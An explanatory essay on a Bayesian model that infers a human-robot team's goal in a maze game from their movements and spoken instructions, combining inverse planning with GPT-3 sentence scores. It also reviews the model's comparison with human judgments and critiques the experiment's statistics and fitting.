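# Ying and Zhi-Xuan's model of inferring a team's goal from actions and instructions

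## The problem of reading a team's goal from words and actions

Goal inference means using what people do and say to work out what they are trying to achieve. Suppose a human and a robot share a maze with four coloured gems in it, and the human wants one of them. The human asks, "Can you pass me the blue key?" The robot sets off towards a key, and the human walks towards a door. An onlooker who has heard the request and can see the whole maze must say which gem the pair are after.

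In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) ask how an onlooker can combine a team's actions and instructions to infer its goal. They built a probabilistic model that scores the actions with a planning algorithm and the instruction with the language model GPT-3. The model's inferences closely matched those of human participants, with a correlation of 0.96. Participants settled on a goal sooner and with less doubt when they had the instruction as well as the actions.

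The human is the *principal*, who knows the goal and may give an instruction. The robot is the *assistant*, and the onlooker is the *observer*, who takes no part. Related work is about how the assistant should infer what the principal wants. The observer has more evidence than the assistant, because the assistant's movements may also be evidence of the goal.

Ying and colleagues presented the work as a poster at the Workshop on Theory of Mind in Communicating Agents, part of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Honolulu. They later published a version in the proceedings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) Fall Symposium, dated 22 January 2024. The arXiv preprint is fuller, with appendices on the experiment's interface and scenes. Lance Ying and Tan Zhi-Xuan contributed equally, and their co-authors are Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua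 Tenenbaum of MIT. While finishing a doctorate at MIT, Zhi-Xuan, now at the National University of Singapore, mentored Ying on combining language models with Bayesian theory of mind.

### The maze and its rules

The maze comes from Doors, Keys & Gems, a game that Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) used with a single player in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Some of the players in that paper plan badly. One uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first, and so can never reach the gem. The paper's algorithm still infers that the player's goal was the blue gem.

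In the two-player version, a human and a robot move about a grid. Each key opens only a door of its own colour and can be used only once. Agents on neighbouring cells can hand things to each other. Only the human may pick up gems, so the robot can help but can't finish the job. Either agent may also wait, which the model penalises 60% as much as any other action.

These rules give the principal a reason to ask for help, since the robot may be on the right side of a locked door when the human is not. They also make behaviour informative, because fetching a key takes steps and the key opens only one door. An agent that fetches a key therefore probably needs something behind a door of the key's colour.

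### Explaining actions by goals

"Probably" is doing some work in that last sentence, and Bayes' rule says how much. Write $g$ for a possible goal and $e$ for the evidence:

$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The *posterior* is the probability of a goal after seeing the evidence. It equals the goal's probability beforehand times the probability of the evidence if that were the goal, divided by the sum of the same product over every possible goal. The division makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

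In an invented example, each of four gems starts with a 25% chance of being the team's goal, and two of them are behind blue doors. A request for the blue key is four times as probable if the team wants one of those two gems as if it wants one of the others, so the request raises those two to 40% each and lowers the others to 10% each. If the human then takes a step that is three times as probable for one of the 40% gems as for any other gem, that gem rises to 67% and the other gem behind a blue door falls to 22%.

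The difficulty lies in $P(e \mid g)$, the probability of the evidence given the goal. For actions, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives an influential answer. It proposes that people expect others to pursue their goals by roughly efficient means, and that they can use this expectation to infer goals from actions. An observer works out how an agent would plan for each possible goal, then favours the goals under which the observed route makes sense. Infants of six to 12 months already seem to expect efficient paths, even from a moving shape on a screen.

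Baker and colleagues made this exact by giving every step a penalty until the agent reaches its goal. The agent usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty, but sometimes doesn't. If the model didn't allow for such errors, one wasted step would permanently rule out the true goal. They then showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes. People guessed each figure's goal during and after the movement and predicted what it would do next, and the researchers compared these judgments with several versions of the model. The results supported inverse planning as an account of people's inferences, at least in mazes of this sort.

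The approach grew into *Bayesian theory of mind* once researchers applied it to beliefs as well as goals. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hungry student who walks past a Korean food truck to look round the far side of a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this judge that the student most wanted Mexican food, although the scene contains no Mexican truck. They assume the student believed one might be round the corner. A rule of thumb such as "people want what they walk towards" can't produce that judgment. An observer may therefore need to know what an agent believes to work out what it wants, which matters a good deal when there are two agents and one of them doesn't know the goal.

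### Explaining words by intentions

The counterpart for speech is *rational speech act theory*. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, develop it from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that talking is a kind of rational action. A listener understands an utterance by asking what meaning would lead a helpful speaker to choose it. This is Bayes' rule again, with the speaker's meaning in place of the goal and the utterance as the evidence.

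Their example has three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker who can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat" says "my friend has glasses". Taken literally, the sentence fits two faces equally well, but people tend to choose the face with only glasses, because a speaker who meant the face with both would have done better to say "hat", which fits that face alone.

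A literal listener only checks which faces a sentence is true of. "Hat" would make this listener certain, while "glasses" would leave an even split between two faces. The speaker chooses each sentence in proportion to how sure it would make the literal listener of the right face. When she means the face with hat and glasses, she says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third of the time. When she means the face with glasses only, she always says "glasses". A listener who reasons about this speaker, and who at first considered the faces equally likely, will be 75% sure that "glasses" refers to the face with glasses only.

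Both theories use Bayes' rule to infer someone's mental state, so Ying and colleagues consider it natural to combine them. For each gem, the observer estimates the probability of the request and the probability of the movements if that gem were the goal.

### Why the full problem is hard

The assistant doesn't start out knowing the goal, so an observer who wanted to model the team faithfully would have to track what the assistant believes about the goal and how it came to believe it. The observer's inference about the goal would then have to include the assistant's own inference. The principal may also see that the assistant is unsure and choose words that will teach it as much as possible. An assistant that expects this will interpret those words differently from one that takes them at face value, so the observer has to model how the assistant interprets them too.

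The regress has no obvious end. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes it for a human and a robot with no onlooker. The robot needs a belief about the human's objective, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about that belief, and so on. An outside observer adds another level of beliefs.

If both partners are perfectly rational and can coordinate perfectly before they start, an optimal pair of strategies exists that avoids the recursion. Fisac and colleagues doubt that humans meet those conditions and look instead for a fixed point. At a fixed point, the way one partner chooses actions and the way the other interprets them fit each other, so neither gains by thinking one level further. They solved this for a toy kitchen with three ingredients, but concede that the computation remains intractable in general.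 There can also be more than one fixed point. If a human presses a blue button to ask for the red object and the robot understands it that way, the arrangement is as stable as the intuitive one, and an observer would need some way to know which of the two the team had settled on.

### One mind for two agents

Ying and colleagues avoid all this by treating the team as a single agent. It has one goal $g$ and one *joint plan* $\pi$, which says what both members will do to reach the goal. The instruction $u$ and the two members' sequences of actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, all come out of that plan:

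$$P(g, \pi, u, a_1, a_2) = P(g)\,P(\pi \mid g)\,P(u \mid \pi)\,P(a_1, a_2 \mid \pi)$$

The model has no term for what the assistant believes, or for what the principal thinks the assistant believes. With four gems, the observer compares four hypotheses by how well the words and movements fit the plan for each.

Earlier work also made this assumption. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, modelled cooperation by having each player imagine itself as part of a "team-agent" that controls every member and seeks the best joint reward. They contrast this with "level-K" planning, in which each player responds to a slightly less sophisticated model of the others. Level-K planning caps the number of levels to avoid an endless regress of players modelling each other, but it doesn't produce cooperation when a player would gain more by not cooperating. An observer that included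 team-agents among its hypotheses could infer which of three hunters were working together after watching a few moves. Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *Too many cooks*, likewise used inverse planning to let cooks divide up kitchen tasks as they worked.

Those hunters and cooks worked in silence, but the assumption looks odd once teammates speak. If the two members really share a mind, both already know the plan, and the principal has no reason to say it aloud. Ying and colleagues raise the objection themselves: "Why communicate the plan, if everybody knows what it is?"

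Part of their answer draws on the *Imagined We*, an account of cooperation whose proponents had faced the same puzzle. In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that no central "We" directs people, though they agree that if one did, people would never need to talk. Instead, each person imagines what "we" want. These imagined versions can differ, and people communicate to bring them back into line. In their simulations, a signaller who alone knows which item on a grid is the target can tell a partner either its colour or its shape. With nine items, any such signal fits at least two of them. Even so, on trials where signalling was the best move, pairs who reasoned as an Imagined We earned 71.5% of the best possible score, compared with 3.7% for pairs using a version of rational speech act theory adapted to the task and 19.4%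 for pairs who considered only which of them was better placed to act. Thinking as a team seems to remove much of the need for deep recursive reasoning.

But it isn't clear that this justifies the single-agent model. Stacy and colleagues include two goals in their equations, the true goal that the speaker knows and the goal that the partners currently take themselves to share. A signal is useful because it brings the shared goal closer to the true one. Ying and colleagues include only one goal, so their model lacks the gap that gave people a reason to talk. They apply the Imagined We to the assistant's reasoning. An assistant that doesn't know the goal can ask what "we" must want, given what we have said and done so far. That is reasonable for an assistant, but it gives less reason for an observer, who can see that one member knows the goal and the other may not, to picture the two as one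 mind.

The main defence of the observer's approximation is that it saves time and computing power. Ying and colleagues call their model a "resource-rational approximation", a term from Lieder and Griffiths (2020). *Resource-rational analysis* defines a resource-rational strategy as one that makes the best use of limited time and computing power. Some independent evidence suggests that people economise in this way. In several of the experiments that Goodman and Frank review, participants did no better than chance when understanding a signal required deeper recursion, and in a later, more complex study only about 15% showed signs of it. If people seldom reason this deeply in such simple games, they may well not do so when watching two agents in a maze.

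But a shortcut isn't resource-rational just because it takes little computation. It also has to do at least as well as any other method the same mind could have run, and results from Fisac and colleagues' kitchen task give some reason to doubt that this one does. With four possible recipes and a somewhat error-prone human, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the human chose actions with the robot's uncertainty in mind and the robot interpreted them on that basis, but only 46% when the human ignored what the robot might be inferring and the robot assumed the human was doing so. The single-agent model is closer to the second case, since its principal acts as if the assistant already had the plan. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the principal in the maze can speak, while the human in the kitchen can't or won't say what the recipe is.

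The shortcut is more likely to fail when the assistant guesses. Suppose the maze holds two blue keys and the robot, unsure which one the human meant, fetches the nearer. The single-agent model assumes that the robot's choice follows from the joint plan, so it counts the choice as new evidence for whichever gem that key helps to reach. An observer who kept track of the robot's beliefs would recognise a guess and largely discount it. The model makes a similar mistake when the robot simply obeys. Obedience mostly repeats what the instruction already revealed, but the model multiplies in both as if they were separate evidence about the plan. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) argue that an external observer is right to learn from both members' actions, and that the danger is an assistant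 that treats its own inactivity as a sign that nobody needs its help. That seems correct if the assistant understands the plan, but it is less convincing if the assistant is still working the plan out.

The 2023 experiment can't show how much this matters. Ying and colleagues compared their model only with a version that ignores instructions, not with a recursive observer. They also generated the action sequences with an automated planner, then altered some by hand to make the goals more varied and ambiguous. The robot in these scenes presumably moves, for the most part, as if it had known the plan from the start, and in that case the single-agent model and a recursive one would tend to give similar results.

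## How the model turns a plan into actions and an instruction

Each of the four factors in the single-agent formula is a step in an imagined history of the team. The team acquires a goal, a joint plan follows from the goal, the human puts part of the plan into words, and both agents act on the plan. Ying and colleagues wrote this history as a *probabilistic program*, a computer program that makes some choices at random and can calculate how probable any set of choices was. Running the program forwards generates imaginary teams, each with a goal, a plan, an instruction and actions. To infer which gem a team is after, the observer works backwards from its words and movements.

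The history starts with a draw among the four gems, each with a probability of 25%. The goal then fixes the plan completely.

### The joint plan

A joint plan here isn't a list of moves. It is a *policy*, which gives a probability to every action that either agent could take in any situation. Ying and colleagues use a *Boltzmann policy*, under which cheaper routes are more probable but mistakes remain possible:

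$$\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_t, g) = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\,Q_g^*(s_t, a_{i,t})\right)}{\sum_{a'_{i,t}} \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\,Q_g^*(s_t, a'_{i,t})\right)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the maze at time $t$, which specifies where both agents stand, who holds which keys and which doors are open. The action of agent $i$ is $a_{i,t}$, and the *temperature* $T$ sets how noisy the policy is. The *Q-value*, $Q_g^*(s_t, a_{i,t})$, is the negative cost of the best plan that starts with that action and ends with the human picking up gem $g$, so lower-cost plans score higher. The denominator sums the same expression over every action available to agent $i$, so that the probabilities sum to one.

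Suppose the human reaches a fork. The best plan that starts with a step right costs 10, and the best plan that starts with a step left costs 12, because it adds one step the wrong way and another coming back. At a temperature of 1, the human goes right with probability 0.88 and left with probability 0.12. Only the difference in cost matters, so plans costing 40 and 42 would give the same probabilities. The probability of going right drops to 0.62 at a temperature of 4, and approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. Ying and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 after comparing several temperatures with human judgments.

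The cost covers what both agents still have to do. If the human wants the blue gem and needs a blue door opened, a step by the robot towards the blue key shortens the remaining plan, so the policy gives that step a high probability. The robot's movements can therefore be evidence about which gem the human wants, even though the robot isn't allowed to pick it up.

### Planning only where the team goes

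Computing each Q-value in the formula requires solving a planning problem. Many earlier methods for inferring what an agent wants use value iteration, which computes a Q-value for every action in every possible state. In the maze, most of that work would be wasted. If a maze had 50 open squares and three doors, the agents' positions and the open or closed doors would combine in 20,000 ways, and the keys would multiply that number. A team that takes 40 steps passes through at most 41 of these states. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that working out a full plan for every goal in advance is intractable outside the simplest problems. Ying and colleagues therefore compute Q-values during the inference, for the states that the team reaches.

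The model plans with real-time adaptive $A^*$. Ordinary $A^*$ search looks for a lowest-cost route by repeatedly extending the partial route with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated cost remaining. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete route it selects has the lowest possible cost.

Koenig and Likhachev (2006), in *Real-Time Adaptive A\**, showed how to reuse the work of one search in the next. Say the shortest route from the human's square to a gem has length 20, and the search also examined another square at distance 5 from the human. The distance from that square to the gem must be at least 15, since otherwise there would be a route to the gem shorter than 20. If the old estimate for the square was 9, the algorithm can raise it to 15, and later searches for the same gem will spend less time on routes through it. Koenig and Likhachev proved that these updates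 never lower an estimate or raise it above the true distance.

They had in mind computer game characters, which have to move smoothly and can't stand still while software plans the whole journey. Such a character searches a little way ahead, moves, and searches again. The observer's problem is similar, because each new state of the maze is one action away from the last and the possible destinations stay the same. But the improved estimates hold for only one destination, so the observer needs a separate set for each gem.

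In their 2024 version of the system, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the planner examine up to 262,144 states from each state one action away from the current one. They based the first estimates on the keys and doors that any route to the gem would require, and they removed pointless actions, such as picking up a key the goal doesn't require. With these measures, the planner ran in close to real time at most steps.

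Turn-taking also reduces the computation needed for planning. In the model, the human acts while the robot waits, then they switch. If each agent has five options, a planner that moved both at once would face 25 combinations at every step. With turns, it faces five, and it can discard a poor move by the human before considering any of the robot's replies. Ying and colleagues cite Craig Boutilier's 1996 work for the claim that this ordering preserves the optimal solution.

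### From a plan to a sentence

The program derives the instruction from the same plan. It first sets the temperature to zero and follows the policy to the gem, which produces one best sequence of actions with no mistakes. It then removes steps left, right, up and down, and keeps actions like unlocking a door or handing over a key. These are the *salient actions*, the ones worth mentioning to the assistant. A plan of several dozen steps may shrink to a single line of code in which the robot unlocks a door, with a note that the door is blue.

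The human then speaks with probability 0.95 if the plan contains at least one salient action, and 0.05 if it contains none, since there is nothing to ask for. Ying and colleagues fixed these numbers rather than fitting them to data.

Silence would therefore be evidence too. In a maze where one gem needs no help from the robot and the other three do, if the human said nothing, the probability that the first gem was the goal would rise from 25% to 86% before anyone moved. The experiment didn't make use of this. Every scene had an instruction, and when Ying and colleagues ran the model without instructions, they left out the instruction part of the model instead of treating the human as silent.

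If the human speaks, GPT-3 supplies the probability of the exact words. Its prompt begins with seven examples, each pairing some salient actions, written in code, with a sentence that asks for them. In one, the robot hands the human a blue key, and the sentence is "Hand me the blue key." In another, the robot hands over a green key and a red key, and the sentence asks for both. The salient actions of whichever plan the observer is considering follow the examples.

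The human has already spoken, so the observer uses the language model to calculate how probable those words were instead of generating a new sentence. Language models produce text in small pieces and give a probability to each possible next piece. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces that make up "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" gives the probability of the whole sentence. *GenGPT3.jl*, a package from MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project that connects GPT-3 to probabilistic programs, has a function for this. In an example from its documentation, the user asks for the tallest mountain on Mars and fixes the answer as "Olympus Mons." The function then returns a weight for that answer instead of generating a new one.

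GPT-3 receives the salient actions from the plan for the blue gem and scores the human's sentence, then does the same for the red gem and each of the others. It gets no picture of the maze and no list of gems. The observer then compares the gems using Bayes' rule, so GPT-3 never guesses the goal. Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Research Statement*, defends this division of labour by arguing that language models cope well with the variety of natural language but were unreliable at planning and at reasoning about other minds. The division is useful even if language models get better at both, because when the observer favours the wrong gem, a researcher can look at the separate numbers and see whether the plan or the sentence score was at fault.

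The scores are small because there are many ways to ask someone to open a door, but this has little effect on the inference. A polite human will say "can you" and "for me" whichever gem the team is after, so those words lower the scores for all four gems by about the same factor, which cancels when the observer divides. Only the words that match or fail to match the plan, here "unlock" and "blue", distinguish the gems.

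This also explains why a fairly weak language model was good enough. Ying and colleagues used Curie, a version of GPT-3, because they found its probabilities reasonably calibrated and did not need the more fluent writing of larger models. In 2024 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added that Curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, was a base model, one not further trained to follow instructions or please human raters. Such training can make a model overconfident, concentrating its probability on a few phrasings. Any other sensible request would then score near zero for every gem, and the observer could learn very little from comparing those scores.

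### Weighing words against movements

Write $\pi_g$ for the joint plan that belongs to goal $g$, and $c$ for the fact that the human spoke. The posterior after $t$ steps is then

$$P(g \mid u, c, a_{1,1:t}, a_{2,1:t}) \propto P(g)\,P(u, c \mid \pi_g) \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(a_{1,\tau} \mid \pi_g)\,P(a_{2,\tau} \mid \pi_g)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side gives each gem a weight, which must be divided by the sum of the weights to give a probability. The term $P(u, c \mid \pi_g)$ is the probability that the human speaks, times GPT-3's score for the words. The large $\Pi$ is a product that includes, for each step so far, one factor for the human's action and one for the robot's.

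The observer doesn't have to recompute the product at each step. It can keep a running weight $w^g$ for each gem:

$$w_0^g = P(g)\,P(u, c \mid \pi_g)$$

$$w_t^g = w_{t-1}^g\,P(a_{1,t} \mid \pi_g)\,P(a_{2,t} \mid \pi_g)$$

$$P_t^g = \frac{w_t^g}{\sum_{g'} w_t^{g'}}$$

The model uses the instruction once, at the start, because the humans in these scenes speak only then. It multiplies the weight again for each later movement.

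This procedure is a version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search, an algorithm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced in 2020. The original algorithm randomly samples hypotheses about the agent's goal and how far it has planned, because there are too many combinations to check them all. Here there are only four gems and one plan for each, so Ying and colleagues calculated the posterior exactly instead of sampling. Any errors the observer makes therefore come from the assumptions about people or from the scores used in the calculation.

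### A request for the blue door

For example, in one of the experiment's mazes, the human can walk straight to the green gem. A red door and a blue door separate the human from the robot and the other three gems. The red gem is closer to the red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closer to the blue door. The human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

In the best plans for the yellow and blue gems, the robot unlocks the blue door. In the best plan for the red gem, it unlocks the red door, and in the plan for the green gem, it has nothing to do. Suppose GPT-3 gives the sentence a probability of 0.02 when the plan includes unlocking the blue door, and 0.0002 when it doesn't. These figures are invented, but the rest of the calculation follows the model.

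The blue gem's weight is its prior of 0.25, times 0.95 for speaking, times 0.02 for the words, which equals 0.00475. Yellow has the same weight. Red's weight is a hundredth of that because the words fit its plan badly. Green's weight is reduced both because the words don't fit its plan and because the human would have had no reason to speak if green were the goal.

The example now skips to the point where the routes to the yellow and blue gems split, ignoring the steps in between. The human has two options and takes the one that leads to the blue gem. If a wrong turn costs 2 more than a right one, this step has a probability of 0.88 if the goal is blue and 0.12 if it is yellow. If the two options are equally good for reaching the red and green gems, the step has a probability of 0.5 under either of those goals.

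| Gem | Probability of speaking | Probability of these words | Weight after the request | Posterior after the request | Probability of the step | Posterior after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.00475 | 0.497 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Yellow | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.00475 | 0.497 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Red | 0.95 | 0.0002 | 0.0000475 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0000025 | 0.0003 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

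The request nearly rules out two gems, but only the step distinguishes between the other two. Without the request, the step would have raised the blue gem's probability only from 0.25 to 0.44 and left red and green at 0.25 each.

Actions can outweigh the request, however. With these figures, the request favours blue over red by 100 to one, while a single step can favour one gem over another by about seven to one. Three steps in a row that suited the red gem and not the blue one would therefore put red ahead.

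### Where the speaker and the actors are too simple

Ying and colleagues call their account of speech "at once somewhat heuristic and overly rational". The heuristic part is the filter, because they chose by hand which kinds of action count as salient, and a different game would need a new list. The filter stands in for the speaker of rational speech act theory. Mentioning only the important actions keeps a request short and useful, but the program doesn't account for what else the listener might be expecting. Ying and colleagues suggest that a more thoughtful speaker would consider several plans the listener could have in mind and mention the actions that distinguish the right one. If two gems required the blue door and only one also required a yellow key, this speaker would make sure to ask for the key.

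The model is overly rational in having speakers describe only the best plan. In the maze above, the red gem is closer to the red door, which suggests that the human could also reach it through the blue door by a longer route. Someone in a hurry might miss the difference and ask for the blue door while wanting the red gem. The policy for actions allows for such mistakes, but the instruction comes from a plan at zero temperature, so the observer assigns the red gem a probability of half a percent.

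People also leave things out of their instructions. When a plan has two salient actions, the examples in the prompt lead GPT-3 to give a higher probability to sentences that mention both, so if a human asks for one key and forgets the other, the model assigns the true goal a lower probability. Ying and colleagues say their model also doesn't account for the preference some humans have for leaving the work to the robot. Such a human may ask for a key that they could have fetched faster themselves, which no optimal plan would include. A later version of the model allows for both partial requests and this preference.

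The Boltzmann policy allows for slips in the players' actions but not for poor planning. The 2020 algorithm was better in this respect, because it modelled agents who look only a short way ahead and so could handle the player who wasted a key. An action that makes the goal unreachable has an infinite cost, so the Boltzmann formula, taken strictly, gives it a probability of zero. If a player takes such an action, the model permanently rules out the true goal.

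Ying and colleagues also noticed, but didn't systematically test, that a human who stands idle for a few extra steps can mislead the inference. This follows from the formula, in which waiting costs 0.6 and walking costs 1. Consider a simplified case where the human can only wait or walk on. If the human should be walking straight to the green gem, each wait adds 0.6 to the cost of the plan and has a probability of about 0.35. If the human has nothing to do until the robot opens a door, waiting costs 0.4 less than walking and has a probability of about 0.6. One idle step hardly matters, and the human may only be looking at the map. But the model treats each step as a fresh decision and multiplies the probabilities, so after ten idle steps the evidence against the green gem is roughly 200 to one.

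## How the model compared with human judgments

Ying and colleagues tested whether people reach the same conclusions as the model. They ran the model on a set of animated scenes, showed the same scenes to human participants, and compared the answers.

### The scenes and the participants

Ying and Zhi-Xuan built six mazes and made two to four action sequences in each, for 20 scenes in total. They also wrote the instructions, some as requests ("Can you unlock the red and blue door for me?") and some as commands ("Pass me the blue key."). Each animation pauses at four or five *judgment points*, where participants say which gems are likely to be the goal. The first comes before anyone has moved, but after the instruction if participants see one.

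The 120 participants, all from the US and fluent in English, joined through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Half saw the scenes with the instruction, and the rest saw them without it. Each person judged 10 of the 20 scenes, so about 30 people rated each scene in each condition.

Participants first completed a tutorial and passed a five-question comprehension test. They earned 15 dollars an hour plus an average bonus of one to three dollars for accurate judgments. The researchers excluded one participant, from the group that saw the instructions, for an unusually low accuracy score. Excluding people for inaccuracy makes participants look more accurate as a group, but one person in 60 can't have made much difference.

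Participants ticked every gem they thought likely, or chose "All Equally Likely", rather than giving probabilities. The researchers divided the probability evenly among the ticked gems, so two ticks meant 50% each and three meant 33.3% each. Someone who favoured the blue gem over the yellow one by 70 to 30 could not report that. The average over 30 people can still take almost any value, and the researchers compared these averages with the model's probabilities.

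### What the instruction changed

In the blue-door maze, people who saw no instruction at first judged the four gems about equally likely. People who saw the request favoured the yellow and blue gems from the start, as the model did. The robot had picked up the blue key by step 20. By then, the model given only the actions had ruled out the red and green gems. People who saw only the actions doubted the red gem but still thought the green one possible. At step 30, when the robot unlocked the blue door, their judgments came to match those of people who had seen the request.

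The model treats fetching the blue key as part of the joint plan, which is evidence against the green gem being the goal because the human can reach that gem without help. The participants may instead have thought of the robot as a separate helper that could pick up a key without knowing whether the human needed it. If so, they weren't treating the team as a single agent, though one scene is weak evidence for this.

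Across all 20 scenes, people and the model gave the true goal these average probabilities:

| | First judgment point | Median judgment point | Last judgment point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, without instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, without instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

People who had seen only the instruction gave the true goal a higher probability than people who had watched half the animation without it (0.51 versus 0.44). For those who had the instruction, the first half of the animation added little, but they still needed the second half to settle on one gem. By the last judgment point, the instruction made almost no difference.

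The instruction also brought people's answers closer together. The standard deviation among participants was 0.150 with the instruction and 0.188 without it, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

### Scoring the guesses

The probability of the true goal doesn't show how an observer divided the rest. Ying and colleagues therefore also report the *Brier score*, which measures the error in a whole set of probabilities. They give this formula:

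$$\sum_i \left(P(g_i) - \mathbf{1}[g_i = g_{\text{true}}]\right)^2$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[g_i = g_{\text{true}}]$ equals 1 for the true gem and 0 for the others. The formula subtracts this value from each gem's probability, squares the differences, and adds them up. Scores range from 0 for an observer who is certain of the true gem to 2 for one who is certain of a wrong gem, so lower is better.

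An observer who gives each of the four gems a 25% probability is off by 0.75 on the true gem and by 0.25 on each of the others. The squares of these errors add up to 0.75. At the first judgment point without instructions, the model gives each gem exactly 25%, but its published score is 0.19. That is 0.75 divided by four, rounded, so the published scores appear to be averages over the gems, not sums. Dividing every score by four doesn't affect any comparison, but anyone who applies the printed formula will get figures four times the published ones.

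On the published scale, with the instruction, people scored 0.10 at the first judgment point and the model scored 0.09. Without the instruction, people scored 0.20 and the model 0.19. By the median point, the scores without the instruction had improved to 0.13 for people and 0.11 for the model, while the scores with it hadn't changed. At the last point, every score was 0.01 or lower.

These scores measure the group's average judgment, which makes people look more accurate than a typical participant is. Suppose the goal is the blue gem, and half the participants tick only blue and half tick only yellow. On the published scale, those who tick blue score 0 and those who tick yellow score 0.5, so the average participant scores 0.25. The average judgment, 50% blue and 50% yellow, scores 0.125.

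### The correlations

The main result is a set of Pearson correlations between the model's probabilities and the participants' average judgments. A Pearson correlation is 1 if the paired numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. Each pair is for one gem at one judgment point. With 20 scenes, four or five judgment points in each, and four gems, there are between 320 and 400 pairs in each condition.

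When both the model and the people had the instructions, their judgments had a correlation of 0.965 (95% confidence interval 0.958 to 0.972). When neither had them, the correlation was 0.925 (0.899 to 0.945). When only the people had them, it was 0.87 (0.827 to 0.903).

Using movements alone, the model's inferences have a correlation of 0.87 with the judgments people make from words and movements together, because the movements make the goal clear by the later judgment points. Much of the full model's correlation of 0.965 therefore comes from inverse planning from actions, which earlier work had already supported. Including the instruction does bring the model closer to people's judgments, since the confidence intervals for the two correlations are far apart. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so the instruction reduces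 the unexplained share of the variation in people's judgments from 24% to 7%.

### How much fitting went into the fit

The model had one adjustable number, the temperature. Ying and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.0625 to 16, each double the one before, and kept the value that gave the best combined correlation with human judgments across the two conditions. They then evaluated the model against those same judgments and had no fresh scenes to test it on.

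Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that a close fit is weak evidence unless readers also know how variable the data are and what other results the theory could have fitted. By that standard, choosing the temperature afterwards weakens the evidence only a little, because one number can't make hundreds of predictions match human judgments, and the correlation stayed high over a wide range of temperatures. With instructions, it began to fall above a temperature of 1, and without them it peaked at 2. Ying and Zhi-Xuan tried a very broad range. When one of two steps costs 2 more than the other, an agent almost never takes the costlier step at the lowest temperature, but takes it 47% of the time at the highest.

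A correlation that changes little with temperature is weak evidence of how many mistakes people expect others to make. Ying and colleagues conclude that people expect a small to moderate amount of noise. The correlation's decline at high temperatures is good evidence that people don't expect the players to move almost at random. The evidence that they expect more than a tiny amount of noise seems weaker.

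The researchers also chose other parts of the model by hand, including the seven examples in the prompt and the list of salient actions. Critics of Bayesian models of the mind complain that researchers can adjust such parts until a model fits whatever people did. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that these critics misdescribe how researchers use the models and don't compare the models with specific alternatives. It is fair to ask for such comparisons from the 2023 experiment too, which compared the model only with a version that left out the instruction.

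Ying and Zhi-Xuan's team also wrote the instructions and the examples in the prompt, and the two are much alike. For example, the instruction "Pass me the blue key" differs by one word from an example in the prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would interpret instructions that people give in their own words.

### Why the correlation is so high

When people had the instruction, the plotted points clustered near 0, 0.5 and 1, because the instruction often narrowed the choice to two gems and the movements later settled it. Any method that correctly sorted the gems into ruled out, still possible and certain would have scored well, even if it got the finer differences wrong. The model did sort the gems as people did, but the correlation of 0.965 is weak evidence that it also reproduces people's exact degrees of doubt.

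The correlation of 0.925 without instructions may be the more impressive result, because people's judgments were more evenly spread in that condition. Ying and colleagues suspect that the correlation was lower there because people were less certain and disagreed more. Noise in human ratings limits how closely any model can correlate with them, and Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, points out that researchers rarely measure this limit. Here the limit was probably close to 1, because with 30 people per scene, a standard deviation of 0.188 leaves a typical error of only about 0.03 in each average. Most of the remaining mismatch is therefore probably a real difference between the model and people.

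Correlation also ignores some kinds of disagreement. Suppose people on average give four gems 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the model gives them 49%, 49%, 1% and 1%. The correlation is 1, even though people rate the last two gems ten times as likely as the model does. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives a similar example, in which two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.94 even though one rater scores too high at the low end and too low at the high end.

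The model gave the true goal a higher probability than people did at every judgment point. At the start, the gap was 13 percentage points when both had the instruction. Ying and colleagues treat the higher probabilities as a sign that the model infers goals well, which is fair if the aim is accuracy, but they are errors if the aim is to describe how people think.

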